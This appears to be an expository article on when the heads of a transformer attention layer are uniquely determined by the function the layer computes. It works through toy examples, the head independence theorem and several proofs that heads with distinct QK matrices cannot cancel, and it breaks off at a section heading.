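# Telling attention heads apart: when the heads of a transformer layer are uniquely determined by what the layer computes

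## What an attention head is and what it means to tell heads apart

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It turns a text into a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word), and passes the sequence through a stack of layers. Information moves between tokens in the attention layers, each of which contains several heads that run in parallel. For every token, each head takes a weighted average of the tokens' vectors and transforms it. The layer adds the heads' results together and passes only the sum to the rest of the network.

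Researchers who study how language models work usually describe attention layers head by head. But a layer adds up its heads' outputs, so two layers with different heads might give the same output on every input. An account of head 5 would then describe one set of weights but reveal little about the layer's behaviour. For the standard layer this almost never happens, apart from harmless changes such as renumbering the heads. This follows from a theorem that *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo and colleagues, 2024) proves, which states that heads that compute their averaging weights differently cannot cancel each other on all inputs.

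### From tokens to a sum over heads

Write the input as a matrix $X$ with $L$ rows, one per token, and $D$ columns. A head has to turn arbitrary scores into averaging weights, and it does so with the softmax function. Given scores $z_1,\dots,z_L$, softmax returns

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{e^{z_1}+\dots+e^{z_L}},$$

which are positive numbers that sum to one. Only differences between scores count. If one score exceeds another by $\ln 3$, its weight is three times as large.

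The scores come from two matrices of size $D\times D_k$, the query matrix $W^Q$ and the key matrix $W^K$. Token $a$ has the query $x_aW^Q$, token $b$ has the key $x_bW^K$, and the score of $b$ for $a$ is the dot product of the two, divided by $\sqrt{D_k}$. Softmax, applied to each row of scores, gives the attention weights. A value matrix $W^V$ of size $D\times D_v$ supplies the vectors that the head averages. For head $i$ the result is

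$$Z_i=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(XW_i^Q)(XW_i^K)^\top}{\sqrt{D_k}}\right)XW_i^V .$$

The usual description then places $Z_1,\dots,Z_h$ side by side in one wide matrix and multiplies it by the output projection $W^O$, which has $hD_v$ rows and $D$ columns. Cut $W^O$ into $h$ blocks $W_i^O$ of $D_v$ rows each. The ordinary rule for multiplying matrices in blocks gives

$$\begin{bmatrix}Z_1&\cdots&Z_h\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}W_1^O\\ \vdots\\ W_h^O\end{bmatrix}=Z_1W_1^O+\dots+Z_hW_h^O .$$

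So concatenating and projecting is the same computation as giving each head its own projection and adding. Two regroupings finish the job. Inside the softmax, $(XW_i^Q)(XW_i^K)^\top$ equals $X\,(W_i^QW_i^{K\top})\,X^\top$. Outside it, $(XW_i^V)W_i^O$ equals $X\,(W_i^VW_i^O)$. Setting

$$A_i=\frac{W_i^QW_i^{K\top}}{\sqrt{D_k}},\qquad B_i=W_i^VW_i^O,$$

one arrives at the form that Tran and colleagues work with:

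$$F(X)=\sum_{i=1}^{h}\mathrm{softmax}(XA_iX^\top)\,XB_i .$$

The head's QK matrix $A_i$ determines its attention weights on every input, and its OV matrix $B_i$ determines what the head writes. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls the same two products, without the scaling factor, the QK circuit and the OV circuit.

Each head has four weight matrices, which enter the function only through these two products. For any invertible $D_k\times D_k$ matrix $M$, replacing $W^Q$ by $W^QM$ and $W^K$ by $W^K(M^{-1})^\top$ leaves $A_i$ unchanged, because the $M$ cancels. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, give 128 as an example of a head dimension in a model of width 4096. At that size, $A_i$ is a 4096-by-4096 matrix of rank at most 128, and the query and key matrices together hold 1,048,576 numbers. The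 $D\times D$ matrices of rank $r$ form a family of dimension $r(2D-r)$, which is 1,032,192 here. This is a standard formula that Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024) also use in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*. The difference, $128^2=16{,}384$, is the number of independent directions per head in which the query and key weights can change without affecting what the layer computes. The value and output matrices have the same kind of freedom.

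The formula is the bare layer. Real ones often add biases and positional encodings, and some of those additions change the answer.

### A layer small enough to check by hand

Take two tokens, $x_1=(1,0)$ and $x_2=(0,1)$. Then $X$ is the identity matrix, and the scores are simply the entries of $A_i$. Let there be two heads with $D_k=D_v=1$:

- Head 1 has $W^Q=(1,0)^\top$, $W^K=(\ln 3,0)^\top$, $W^V=(1,0)^\top$ and output block $(0,4)$.
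- Head 2 has $W^Q=(0,1)^\top$, $W^K=(\ln 3,0)^\top$, $W^V=(0,1)^\top$ and output block $(4,0)$.

Multiplying out,

$$A_1=\begin{bmatrix}\ln 3&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\;
B_1=\begin{bmatrix}0&4\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad
A_2=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\\ln 3&0\end{bmatrix},\;
B_2=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\4&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

For token 1, head 1 has scores $\ln 3$ and $0$, so its weights are ¾ and ¼. It averages the rows of $XB_1$, which are $(0,4)$ and $(0,0)$, using these weights, so it contributes $(0,3)$. The other entries are computed the same way.

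| | Head 1 weights | Head 1 adds | Head 2 weights | Head 2 adds | Layer output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | ¾, ¼ | (0, 3) | ½, ½ | (2, 0) | (2, 3) |
| Token 2 | ½, ½ | (0, 2) | ¾, ¼ | (1, 0) | (1, 2) |

The concatenation route agrees. For token 1 the two heads produce the single numbers ¾ and ½ before projection, and $\tfrac34(0,4)+\tfrac12(4,0)=(2,3)$.

Now swap head 1 for an impostor with

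$$A_1'=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&\ln 3\end{bmatrix},\qquad B_1'=\begin{bmatrix}0&5\\0&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

The impostor's weights are ½, ½ for token 1 and ¼, ¾ for token 2. It uses them to average $(0,5)$ and $(0,1)$, and contributes $(0,3)$ and $(0,2)$, the same as the original. The two layers therefore have the same outputs on this input, although the attention weights differ in every entry. Their outputs differ on the single token $(1,0)$. Softmax over one score is always 1, so the layer returns $x(B_1+B_2)$, which is $(0,4)$ for the original and $(0,5)$ with the impostor.

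### Symmetries, identifiability and "generic" weights

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) defines a symmetry, in the strict sense, as a change of weights that leaves the network's function the same on every input. The survey also covers looser notions, including changes that preserve outputs only on a particular batch of data. The impostor is a symmetry only in this batch-specific sense.

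Symmetries can be applied one after another, and each can be undone, so they form a group. The group $GL(n)$ consists of the invertible $n$-by-$n$ matrices, and $S_h$ consists of the $h!$ ways to reorder $h$ heads. An attention layer has a copy of $GL(D_k)$ for each head's query and key matrices, a copy of $GL(D_v)$ for each head's value matrix and output block, and one $S_h$ for the order of the heads. In the toy layer, $GL(1)$ is the group of nonzero numbers. For example, doubling head 1's query matrix and halving its key matrix doesn't change what the layer computes. These symmetries are easy to see, but it is hard to determine whether there are any others.

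A quantity is identifiable if the function determines it, possibly up to a stated ambiguity. A fibre is the set of all weights that give the same function. Weights are identifiable up to a group of transformations if those transformations can turn any weights in a fibre into any others in that fibre. Konda (2026) notes in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* that one can infer a property from the function only if the property is constant on each fibre. "Head 3 puts most of its weight on the previous token" fails this test because renumbering the heads doesn't change the function, but "some head puts most of its weight on the previous token" may pass.

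What a layer computes does not always determine its heads. If two heads have the same QK matrix, their attention weights agree on every input, so the layer depends on their OV matrices only through the sum. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses this to split one head into two that share its QK matrix and carry fractions $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ of its OV matrix. Bhattamishra and colleagues use the same fact to prove non-uniqueness. When all heads share one QK matrix, a fixed value vector can be divided among them in any proportions without changing the function. The heads are also not unique if one has a zero OV matrix, since its QK matrix could be anything. In *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, Kim and Kim (2026) handle both cases by merging heads with equal QK matrices, summing their OV matrices, and dropping any merged head whose sum is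 zero. The uniqueness question should be asked about the canonical heads that remain.

Two QK matrices coincide only if all their corresponding entries are equal, which has probability zero when the weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* when they describe the conditions of the 2024 theorem as holding almost surely. Theorems in this area usually hold for generic weights, meaning all weights except a set of measure zero. Henry and colleagues use a slightly stronger version, in which the exceptions all solve some system of polynomial equations.

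The argument is sound for weights at initialisation, but trained weights are not a random draw. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, points out that learning exerts a selection pressure, which may favour redundant weights because they are simple. The measure-zero argument also doesn't rule out nearly identical heads, since two QK matrices that differ only in the ninth decimal place count as distinct.

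### What the observer has to work with

Much of the confusion about whether heads are "identifiable" comes from mixing up what different observers can see.

Anyone with the weights can compute $\mathrm{softmax}(XA_iX^\top)XB_i$ for each head, needing only a convention about what counts as the head's output. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) writes the attention output as a sum of separate head outputs, which shows each head's contribution. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) instead measures $Z_i$, the head's output before the projection, on the grounds that the projection mixes the heads and could make their contributions cancel. Doubling head 1's value matrix in the toy layer and halving its output block changes $Z_1$ from ¾ to 1½ but leaves the contribution after projection at $(0,3)$. The size of $Z_i$ therefore depends partly on a choice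 of factors that does not affect the layer's function. Knowing the weights also leaves open whether other weights with the same function would have given different heads.

**The observer chooses the inputs and sees only the outputs,** like someone querying a model through an interface. In the set-up of Bhattamishra and colleagues, the learner submits any sequence of vectors and gets back one number, computed at the last token. Kim and Kim keep that set-up and state that the learner sees neither attention weights nor individual head outputs. What the outputs on all inputs determine is a separate question from how to find it with finitely many queries. Bhattamishra and colleagues answer both questions for a single head. They show that if the value vector is not zero, the QK matrix and the value vector can be recovered exactly, with a number of queries proportional to the square of the token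 dimension. With several heads, at most the canonical heads can be recovered. The separate query and key matrices cannot be recovered in either case.

**One summed output is available.** On any given input, a later layer of the same network receives only the sum of the heads' outputs. For token 1 it receives $(2,3)$, which could be $(0,3)+(2,0)$ or $(1,1)+(1,2)$. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) calls this head-channel non-identifiability, meaning that no downstream linear map can recover a chosen head's contribution from the sum alone. This is true of sums of vectors in general and has little to do with attention. It raises the question of what the rest of the network can use. Brunner and colleagues began a related line of work on whether attention weights are unique at a fixed input. Konda contrasts that work with identification from the entire function,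 and Kim and Kim likewise describe it as a different access model.

A result about one of these observers does not refute a result about another. For example, the toy layer's two heads cannot be recovered from the single output $(2,3)$, but the layer's function determines $A_1$, $B_1$, $A_2$ and $B_2$ up to the order of the heads.

### The same question for older networks

Robert Hecht-Nielsen raised this question in 1990, long before attention, for feed-forward networks, in which each hidden unit applies a fixed function to a weighted sum of its inputs. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights doesn't change what the network computes. If the function is tanh, neither does flipping the sign of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that for an irreducible network with one hidden layer of tanh units, no other changes to the weights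 leave the output the same for every input. Farrugia-Roberts lists the cases that irreducibility excludes: a unit with zero outgoing weight, a unit with zero incoming weight, and a pair of units whose incoming weights and biases are equal or exactly opposite. In attention, a zero outgoing weight corresponds closely to a zero OV matrix, and a duplicated unit to a repeated QK matrix. The remaining case is different. A unit with zero incoming weight is constant, so the output bias can absorb it, but a head with a zero QK matrix computes the plain average of the tokens, which still depends on the input.

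In 1993 Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, extended the result to tanh networks of any depth. They showed that, under generic conditions, a network's outputs on all inputs determine the number of layers, the number of units and every weight, up to the same exchanges and sign flips. Their proof lets a single input take complex values. The tanh function has evenly spaced poles (points where it blows up), so each first-layer unit produces an evenly spaced row of them, and the spacing gives the unit's weight up to sign. The poles of each later layer accumulate at the poles of the layer before. Repeatedly taking the accumulation points until none remain, and counting the steps, gives the depth. The conditions must again exclude duplicated units, among other cases, because the output depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights.

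Results for other activation functions followed through the 1990s, and results for ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, began to appear in 2020. Zhao and colleagues describe hidden symmetries in ReLU networks that exchanges and rescalings do not explain. In the simplest case, a unit never switches on, so its weights can be altered freely without changing the network's output.

In August 2024 Henry and colleagues proved that the function computed by a single softmax attention head in a single layer determines the head's two products, unless that function is zero everywhere. Two months later Tran and colleagues gave the first full answer for several heads, in a paper published at ICLR 2025. They needed it to build networks that take the weights of other transformers as input, for instance to predict how well those transformers generalise. Such a network should treat two sets of weights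 alike when both define the same layer. In October 2026 Konda proved that the function of a stack of single-head softmax layers generically determines the QK matrices, expressed in the coordinates of the original input, and the product of all the value maps. Konda leaves stacks with several heads per layer for future work.

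## Testing whether different heads can cancel each other

Renumbering the heads of an attention layer, or changing bases inside them, never changes what the layer computes. To test whether any other change of weights can leave the function unchanged, we can combine the heads of two layers into one layer, reversing the sign of every OV matrix from the second. The combined layer outputs the difference between the two, so they compute the same function exactly when the combined heads sum to zero on every input. The question is then whether heads with different QK matrices can cancel in this way.

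### What the theorem states

The head independence theorem, which Tran and colleagues proved in 2024, rules it out. Let $A_1,\dots,A_h$ and $B_1,\dots,B_h$ be real $D\times D$ matrices, and suppose that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{h}\mathrm{softmax}(XA_iX^\top)\,XB_i=0\qquad\text{for every length }L\text{ and every }X\in\mathbb{R}^{L\times D}.$$

If $A_1,\dots,A_h$ are pairwise distinct, then $B_1=\dots=B_h=0$.

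The theorem holds for any number of heads and any ranks. For example, if tokens have a single coordinate, each QK matrix is a single number. Even if a layer had a thousand heads, each with a different number, no head's contribution would be a combination of the others'.

When the QK matrices are distinct, the theorem forces the OV matrices to vanish only if the layer's total output is zero on every input. A working layer doesn't meet that condition on the output. For example, the two-head toy layer has distinct QK matrices but returns $(2,3)$ for its first token, so the theorem does not imply that its OV matrices are zero. The contrapositive is more useful because it guarantees that if the QK matrices are distinct and at least one OV matrix is nonzero, then some input produces a nonzero output.

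The words "every input" matter just as much, because the theorem does not rule out cancellation on a single input, which is easy to arrange. Suppose head 1 of the toy layer and its impostor are in the same layer, with the sign of the impostor's OV matrix reversed. Neither OV matrix is zero, yet the two heads cancel completely on the two-token input $(1,0),(0,1)$. They do not cancel on the single token $(1,0)$. The theorem also gives no lower bound on how much output must remain on other inputs.

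Tran and colleagues prove that no head with a nonzero OV matrix can be replaced, on all inputs, by heads with other QK matrices. This property is called linear independence, and it concerns the functions the heads compute, regardless of what the heads are useful for. Their description of the result, that "each individual head plays its own unique role", is broader than what they prove.

### One altered token among copies

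The most direct way to rule out cancellation would be to find inputs on which only one head contributes. Bhattamishra and colleagues do this for heads that operate in mutually orthogonal subspaces. If every token lies in one head's subspace, the value vectors of all the other heads are perpendicular to every token, so those heads output zero and the layer reduces to a single head. But this requires the value vectors of different heads to be exactly perpendicular, which has probability zero for weights drawn at random. In general, all heads contribute at once, and a proof has to separate their contributions within the sum.

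A sequence of nearly identical tokens makes this possible. Take a token $q$ and a change $u$, both row vectors. Build a sequence from one altered token, $q+u$, followed by $m$ copies of $q$, and look at the layer's output at the last copy. For head $i$, the score of a copy is $qA_iq^\top$, and the score of the altered token is larger by

$$s_i=qA_iu^\top .$$

With $r_i=e^{s_i}$, the head puts weight $r_i/(m+r_i)$ on the altered token, and the copies share the remaining $m/(m+r_i)$. The weighted average of the tokens is therefore $q$ plus that fraction of $u$, and multiplying by the OV matrix gives the head's contribution:

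$$qB_i+\frac{r_i}{m+r_i}\,uB_i .$$

This is the repeated-token identity of Kim and Kim, who state it for heads that output a single number. The QK matrix enters only through $r_i$, and the OV matrix only through $qB_i$ and $c_i=uB_i$. The part $qB_i$ does not depend on $m$, and it is easy to remove. On the one-token sequence $q$, the layer outputs the sum of all the $qB_i$. Subtract that output and what remains is

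$$R(m)=\sum_{i=1}^{h}\frac{c_i\,r_i}{m+r_i}.$$

The calculation also holds in a language model where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, because the last copy still attends to the whole sequence.

For example, in the toy layer, let $q=(1,0)$ and $u=(1,1)$, so the altered token is $(2,1)$. Then $s_1=\ln 3$ and $s_2=0$, so $r_1=3$ and $r_2=1$, and we also have $c_1=(0,4)$ and $c_2=(4,0)$. The single token $q$ produces $(0,4)$.

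| Copies $m$ | Layer output at the last copy | After subtracting $(0,4)$ | Sum of the two coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 7) | (2, 3) | 5 |
| 2 | (1.33, 6.4) | (1.33, 2.4) | 3.73 |
| 3 | (1, 6) | (1, 2) | 3 |
| 9 | (0.4, 5) | (0.4, 1) | 1.4 |

The last column follows the formula $\frac{4}{m+1}+\frac{12}{m+3}$, where the first term comes from head 2 and the second from head 1. The two heads in this layer happen to write to different coordinates, so one could separate them by eye. The last column is designed to combine their outputs, as most layers do, but the two contributions still fall differently as $m$ grows.

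### Choosing tokens that separate the heads

If two heads had the same $r$, their terms in $R(m)$ would fall in exactly the same way and could cancel for every $m$. Heads with equal QK matrices are always in this position. For heads with different QK matrices, an unlucky choice of tokens can have the same effect. In the toy layer

$$s_1=q_1u_1\ln 3,\qquad s_2=q_2u_1\ln 3,$$

so any $q$ with two equal coordinates makes the heads indistinguishable, and so does any $u$ whose first coordinate is zero.

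However, few choices of $q$ and $u$ make $s_i$ and $s_j$ equal, which happens only if $q(A_i-A_j)u^\top=0$. Kim and Kim pick $u$ first. Since $A_i-A_j$ is not the zero matrix, the vectors $u$ for which $(A_i-A_j)u^\top=0$ form a proper subspace of $\mathbb{R}^D$. A layer with 32 heads has 496 pairs, hence at most 496 such subspaces, and finitely many of them can't fill $\mathbb{R}^D$. They then fix a $u$ outside all these subspaces. For this $u$, each pair's equation confines $q$ to a hyperplane, and since there are finitely many hyperplanes, almost every $q$ lies outside all of them.

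Tran and colleagues reach the same conclusion in one step. They treat each $s_i$ as a polynomial in the coordinates of the two vectors and multiply together the differences for all pairs. A product of nonzero polynomials is nonzero, so there are vectors at which no difference vanishes. Either way, the usable vectors $u$ fill an open region of the space, and the last step of the proof uses this.

### Why the contributions cannot cancel

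Now suppose that the layer's output is zero on every input, and choose $q$ and $u$ so that $r_1,\dots,r_h$ are all different. Pick any one coordinate of the output, and let $a_i$ be that coordinate of $r_ic_i$. Then

$$\frac{a_1}{m+r_1}+\dots+\frac{a_h}{m+r_h}=0\qquad\text{for }m=1,2,3,\dots$$

Multiplying through by all the denominators turns this into

$$\sum_{i=1}^{h}a_i\prod_{j\neq i}(m+r_j)=0 .$$

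The left side is a polynomial in $m$ of degree at most $h-1$, and it vanishes at every positive integer. A polynomial with infinitely many zeros is the zero polynomial, so the equation holds for every number $m$, including numbers that could never count tokens. Put $m=-r_k$. Every product except the $k$-th contains the factor $m+r_k$ and disappears, which leaves

$$a_k\prod_{j\neq k}(r_j-r_k)=0 .$$

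The $r$'s are all different, so the product is not zero and $a_k$ must be. The same reasoning applies to each head in turn.

The substitution works because each head's term has its own pole, at $m=-r_i$. In the toy layer's formula $\frac{4}{m+1}+\frac{12}{m+3}$, the second term grows without limit as $m$ approaches $-3$, while the first approaches $-2$, so no multiple of the first term can cancel the second. The poles come from the softmax denominator, and in attention without softmax, heads with different QK matrices can cancel.

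The last step is to go from single directions $u$ to whole OV matrices. The argument so far shows that $uB_i=0$ for every head and every usable $u$. The usable vectors fill an open region, so they include $D$ linearly independent vectors. A matrix that sends $D$ linearly independent vectors to zero is the zero matrix, so $B_i=0$ for every $i$, which proves the theorem.

A nonzero polynomial of degree at most $h-1$ can't vanish at $h$ different points, so the proof needs only the values $m=1,\dots,h$. For $h$ heads, it is therefore enough to assume that the output is zero on sequences of up to $h+1$ tokens, which is weaker than what the theorem assumes.

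### The determinant in the original proof

Tran and colleagues start from the same kind of sequence, a token $x$ followed by copies of a token $y$, but take the output at $x$ instead of at a copy. With $z=x-y$ and $m$ copies, and after a similar subtraction, each head contributes a multiple of $1/(e^{s_i}+m)$, where $s_i$ is now $xA_iz^\top$. (Their formulas write $L$ for the number of copies as well as for the length of the sequence, although a sequence of length $L$ has only $L-1$ copies. Since $L$ is free to vary, the slip does no harm.)

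They then vary something else. Instead of counting copies, they scale $z$ by a real number $t$, which replaces $s_i$ by $ts_i$. Each $t$ produces a list of $h$ numbers,

$$\left(\frac{1}{e^{ts_1}+m},\ \dots,\ \frac{1}{e^{ts_h}+m}\right).$$

If the output is zero, the heads' OV terms, weighted by this list, must add up to zero for every $t$. If the lists for some $h$ values of $t$ are linearly independent, they span the whole $h$-dimensional space, so the OV terms must add up to zero under every weighting. Giving weight 1 to a single head and 0 to the rest then shows that this head's OV term is zero. It remains to find $t_1,\dots,t_h$ and a number of copies $m$ for which the $h\times h$ matrix with entries $1/(e^{t_is_j}+m)$ has a nonzero determinant.

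Induction on the number of heads gives values of $t_1,\dots,t_h$ and $m$ for which the determinant is nonzero. With one head, the only entry is positive. With more heads, expanding the determinant along its first row gives a term that is the product of $1/(e^{t_1s_1}+m)$ and a smaller determinant of the same kind, with one head fewer. By the induction hypothesis, this smaller determinant is nonzero for suitable $t_2,\dots,t_h$ and all but finitely many $m$. Now suppose $m$ is a real variable approaching $-e^{t_1s_1}$. If $t_1$ is large enough in the right direction, only the first entry grows without bound, while the smaller determinant stays away from zero and all the other terms of the expansion stay bounded. The full determinant therefore can't be zero for all $m$. Since it is a ratio of two polynomials in $m$, it has finitely many zeros, and some positive integer avoids them.

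The determinant proof depends on the same blow-up at $m=-r$ as the polynomial proof, inside a longer induction. Most of the extra work comes from varying $t$. Varying the number of copies instead would give a Cauchy matrix, with entries $1/(m_i+r_j)$. A standard formula shows that its determinant is nonzero whenever the $m$'s are all different and the $r$'s are all different. The induction also shows only that some number of copies works, and gives no bound on that number.

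### A proof without repeated tokens

Both proofs need copies of a token to be interchangeable. Many models use positional encodings that make the score between two tokens depend on the distance between them. Two copies of $q$ can then receive different scores, and the simple fraction $r/(m+r)$ no longer applies. In a 2026 paper, Tran and colleagues use a different method to prove a version of the theorem that covers this case. They describe their result as a statement on the linear independence of attention heads.

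They multiply the equation "output equals zero" by all the softmax denominators. Leaving positions aside, the result for the token $x_k$ is

$$\sum_{(t_1,\dots,t_h)}\exp\!\Big(\sum_{i}x_kA_ix_{t_i}^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i x_{t_i}B_i\Big)=0,$$

with one term for every way of assigning a token $t_i$ to each head $i$. Four heads on three tokens give $3^4=81$ terms. The expression is an exponential polynomial, a sum of exponentials multiplied by polynomials. If the exponents differ by non-constant polynomials, such exponentials are linearly independent, so once one has collected the terms with equal exponents, every coefficient must vanish separately.

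We can see how this works with just two heads and two tokens. Let $x$ be the token whose output we examine, and let $y$ be the other token.

| Token assigned to head 1 | Token assigned to head 2 | Exponent | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $x$ | $xA_1x^\top+xA_2x^\top$ | $x(B_1+B_2)$ |
| $x$ | $y$ | $xA_1x^\top+xA_2y^\top$ | $xB_1+yB_2$ |
| $y$ | $x$ | $xA_1y^\top+xA_2x^\top$ | $yB_1+xB_2$ |
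| $y$ | $y$ | $xA_1y^\top+xA_2y^\top$ | $y(B_1+B_2)$ |

If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are distinct and nonzero, the exponent in the second row differs from all the others. Its coefficient $xB_1+yB_2$ must therefore be zero for all $x$ and $y$, so both OV matrices are zero.

With more heads, many exponents coincide and their coefficients mix. Tran and colleagues use Hall's marriage theorem and the Möbius function on partitions, both from combinatorics, to show that the mixed equations still imply that the OV matrices are zero. Their theorem also assumes that none of the position-dependent QK matrices is zero, which the 2024 theorem does not require. For a layer without positional encodings, the repeated-token proof is far shorter and assumes less.

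### Two tokens are not enough

The theorem assumes that the output is zero at every length, and the polynomial proof uses lengths up to $h+1$. Shorter sequences are enough for two heads, which can't cancel on all inputs of one or two tokens. The table of exponents shows this when neither QK matrix is zero. However, four heads can cancel on all inputs of these lengths.

Take any nonzero matrices $A$ and $C$ with $C\neq\pm A$, any nonzero OV matrix $B$, and the four heads

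$$(A,B),\quad(-A,B),\quad(C,-B),\quad(-C,-B).$$

Their QK matrices are pairwise distinct. On a single token $x$ they contribute $xB$, $xB$, $-xB$ and $-xB$, which add up to zero. On two tokens, a head with QK matrix $A$ puts weight $1/(1+e^{-s})$ on the other token, where $s$ is the difference between the two scores. Changing $A$ to $-A$ changes $s$ to $-s$, and

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}+\frac{1}{1+e^{s}}=1$$

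whatever $s$ is. The heads with $A$ and $-A$ therefore put a combined weight of 1 on each of the two tokens $x$ and $y$, and together they contribute $(x+y)B$. The heads with $C$ and $-C$ contribute $-(x+y)B$. The total is zero on every input of one or two tokens.

The heads no longer balance once there is a third token. Let each token be a single number, with $A=\ln 2$, $C=\ln 4$ and $B=1$. Take $q=1$ and change it to $2$, so that $s$ is $\ln 2$ for the first head and $\ln 4$ for the third. The table gives each head's weighted average at the last token.

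| QK number | OV number | Average on (2, 1) | Average on (2, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ln 2$ | 1 | 1.667 | 1.500 |
| $-\ln 2$ | 1 | 1.333 | 1.200 |
| $\ln 4$ | −1 | 1.800 | 1.667 |
| $-\ln 4$ | −1 | 1.200 | 1.111 |
| Layer output | | 0 | −0.078 |

The repeated-token identity traces the leftover to the weight on the altered token. With two copies of $q$, a pair of heads with opposite QK matrices puts on it a combined weight of

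$$\frac{r}{2+r}+\frac{1/r}{2+1/r},$$

which is $0.700$ for $s=\ln 2$ and $0.778$ for $s=\ln 4$. With one copy both sums are exactly 1. With three copies they are $0.543$ and $0.648$, further apart still.

The leftover can be small. For $s=0.1$ and $s=0.2$, the two sums at three tokens are $0.6674$ and $0.6696$, so the four heads nearly cancel there too. The difference can be detected with exact arithmetic but may be lost if the outputs are rounded.

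The exception at two tokens has a familiar source. The weight on the altered token can be rewritten as

$$\frac{r}{m+r}=\frac12+\frac12\tanh\!\left(\frac{s-\ln m}{2}\right),$$

so on these inputs a head behaves like a tanh unit with bias $-\tfrac12\ln m$. With one copy the bias is zero, and replacing $A$ by $-A$ flips the incoming weight, as in the sign-flip symmetry of tanh networks. With two or more copies the bias is not zero, and reversing the QK matrix leaves it where it was, so the flip no longer matches.

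This also shows which heads can cancel on two tokens. Tanh curves without a bias approach their limits at speeds set by the size of $s$, so only heads with opposite QK matrices can offset each other. A set of heads with distinct QK matrices and nonzero OV matrices cancels on all inputs of one or two tokens exactly when every head with a nonzero QK matrix has a partner with the opposite QK matrix and the same OV matrix, and the OV matrices of all the heads add up to zero. Three heads can cancel if one has a zero QK matrix, as in $(A,B)$, $(-A,B)$ and $(0,-2B)$. For generic weights, no two QK matrices are opposite, so inputs of two tokens are enough to rule out cancellation.

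Tran and colleagues found the same exception through their determinant. They remark that for a fixed number of copies $L$ there may be no suitable $t_1,\dots,t_h$, for example when there are four or more heads with $s_1+s_2=s_3+s_4=0$. The columns of their matrix for $s_1$ and $s_2$ then have the same sum as those for $s_3$ and $s_4$, so the determinant is zero for every choice of $t$. They do not restrict $L$ in the remark, but the example works only for $L=1$, that is, for sequences of two tokens. With two copies, the entries for $s$ and $-s$ add up to $0.650$ at $ts=\ln 2$ and to $0.611$ at $ts=\ln 4$, so the two pairs of columns no longer have the same sum.

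### Three tokens are enough

Kim and Kim proved in August 2026 that three tokens always suffice, however many heads there are. Their proof also uses poles, but in a different variable from the polynomial proof. They hold the number of copies at two and vary the size of the alteration, using the sequence $q+tu,\;q,\;q$ for real $t$. After subtracting the output at $t=0$ and dividing by $t$, each head contributes a multiple of

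$$p_s(t)=\frac{e^{st}}{2+e^{st}},$$

where $s$ again stands for $qAu^\top$. The task is to show that such curves can't cancel for all $t$ when their $s$ values are different.

Let $t$ take complex values. The denominator of $p_s$ vanishes where $e^{st}=-2$, which happens at the points

$$t=\frac{\ln 2+i(2n+1)\pi}{s},\qquad n\text{ any integer}.$$

They lie on a vertical line in the complex plane, at horizontal position $\ln 2/s$, so different values of $s$ give different lines. For the four heads in the numerical example, the lines are at $1$, $-1$, $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$.

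Suppose some combination of the curves is zero for all real $t$. By the identity theorem, it is then zero at every complex $t$ where it is defined, so it can't blow up anywhere. But near a point on the line of one head, only that head's curve blows up, so its coefficient must be zero. A head with $s=0$ has no pole, because its curve is the constant $\tfrac13$, but its coefficient must also be zero because all the others are.

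The same calculation explains the failure at two tokens. With a single copy, the denominator is $1+e^{st}$, and since $\ln 1=0$, every pole sits at horizontal position zero. The poles for $s$ and $-s$ are then the same points, and adding the two curves cancels them. The argument works for any fixed number of copies from two upwards, because the logarithm of that number is nonzero. One fixed length of at least three is therefore enough.

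Kim and Kim work with a layer that returns one number at the last token. Their result is stronger than it may look, because observing only this output is enough to exclude cancellation. In *Finite Probes Suffice*, Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to layers with full OV matrices. They look at the output row of a repeated token, where the coefficient of each curve is the vector $uB_i$ instead of a number, and conclude in the same way that every $B_i$ is zero.

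For positive values of $s$, Sarangi and colleagues give an argument about these real sequences that doesn't use complex numbers, as part of a longer proof. As $t$ grows, $p_s(t)$ approaches 1 and the gap shrinks like $2e^{-st}$. The curve with the smallest $s$ approaches 1 most slowly, so eventually nothing else in the sum is large enough to offset its gap, and its coefficient must be zero. Repeating the argument with the remaining curves shows that their coefficients are zero too.

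This reasoning fails when two heads have opposite QK matrices, because one of their two values of $s$ is then always negative. For large $t$, the curve for $-s$ is close to $\tfrac12e^{-st}$, which shrinks at the same rate as the gap for $s$. Four times the curve for $-s$ would cancel the gap's leading term, and one would then have to compare the smaller terms. Looking at the poles avoids this comparison, because the poles for $s$ and $-s$ lie on opposite sides of zero.

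Sarangi and colleagues prove another lemma, for ordinary tanh networks, that covers both signs at once. Its proof also uses poles. The lemma states that the functions $1,\tanh(w_1t+b_1),\dots,\tanh(w_kt+b_k)$ are linearly independent if no $w_j$ is zero and the ratios $b_j/w_j$ are all different. For heads on a sequence with $m$ copies, the ratio is $-\ln m/s$, so the ratios differ when $m\ge 2$ but are all zero when $m=1$.

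If a set of heads cancels on all three-token inputs, every OV matrix must be zero, so the heads cancel on inputs of every length. Applying this to the combined heads of two layers gives the lemma as Sarangi and colleagues state it: two attention layers that agree on every three-token input agree on every input.

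## Deciding whether two sets of weights compute the same layer

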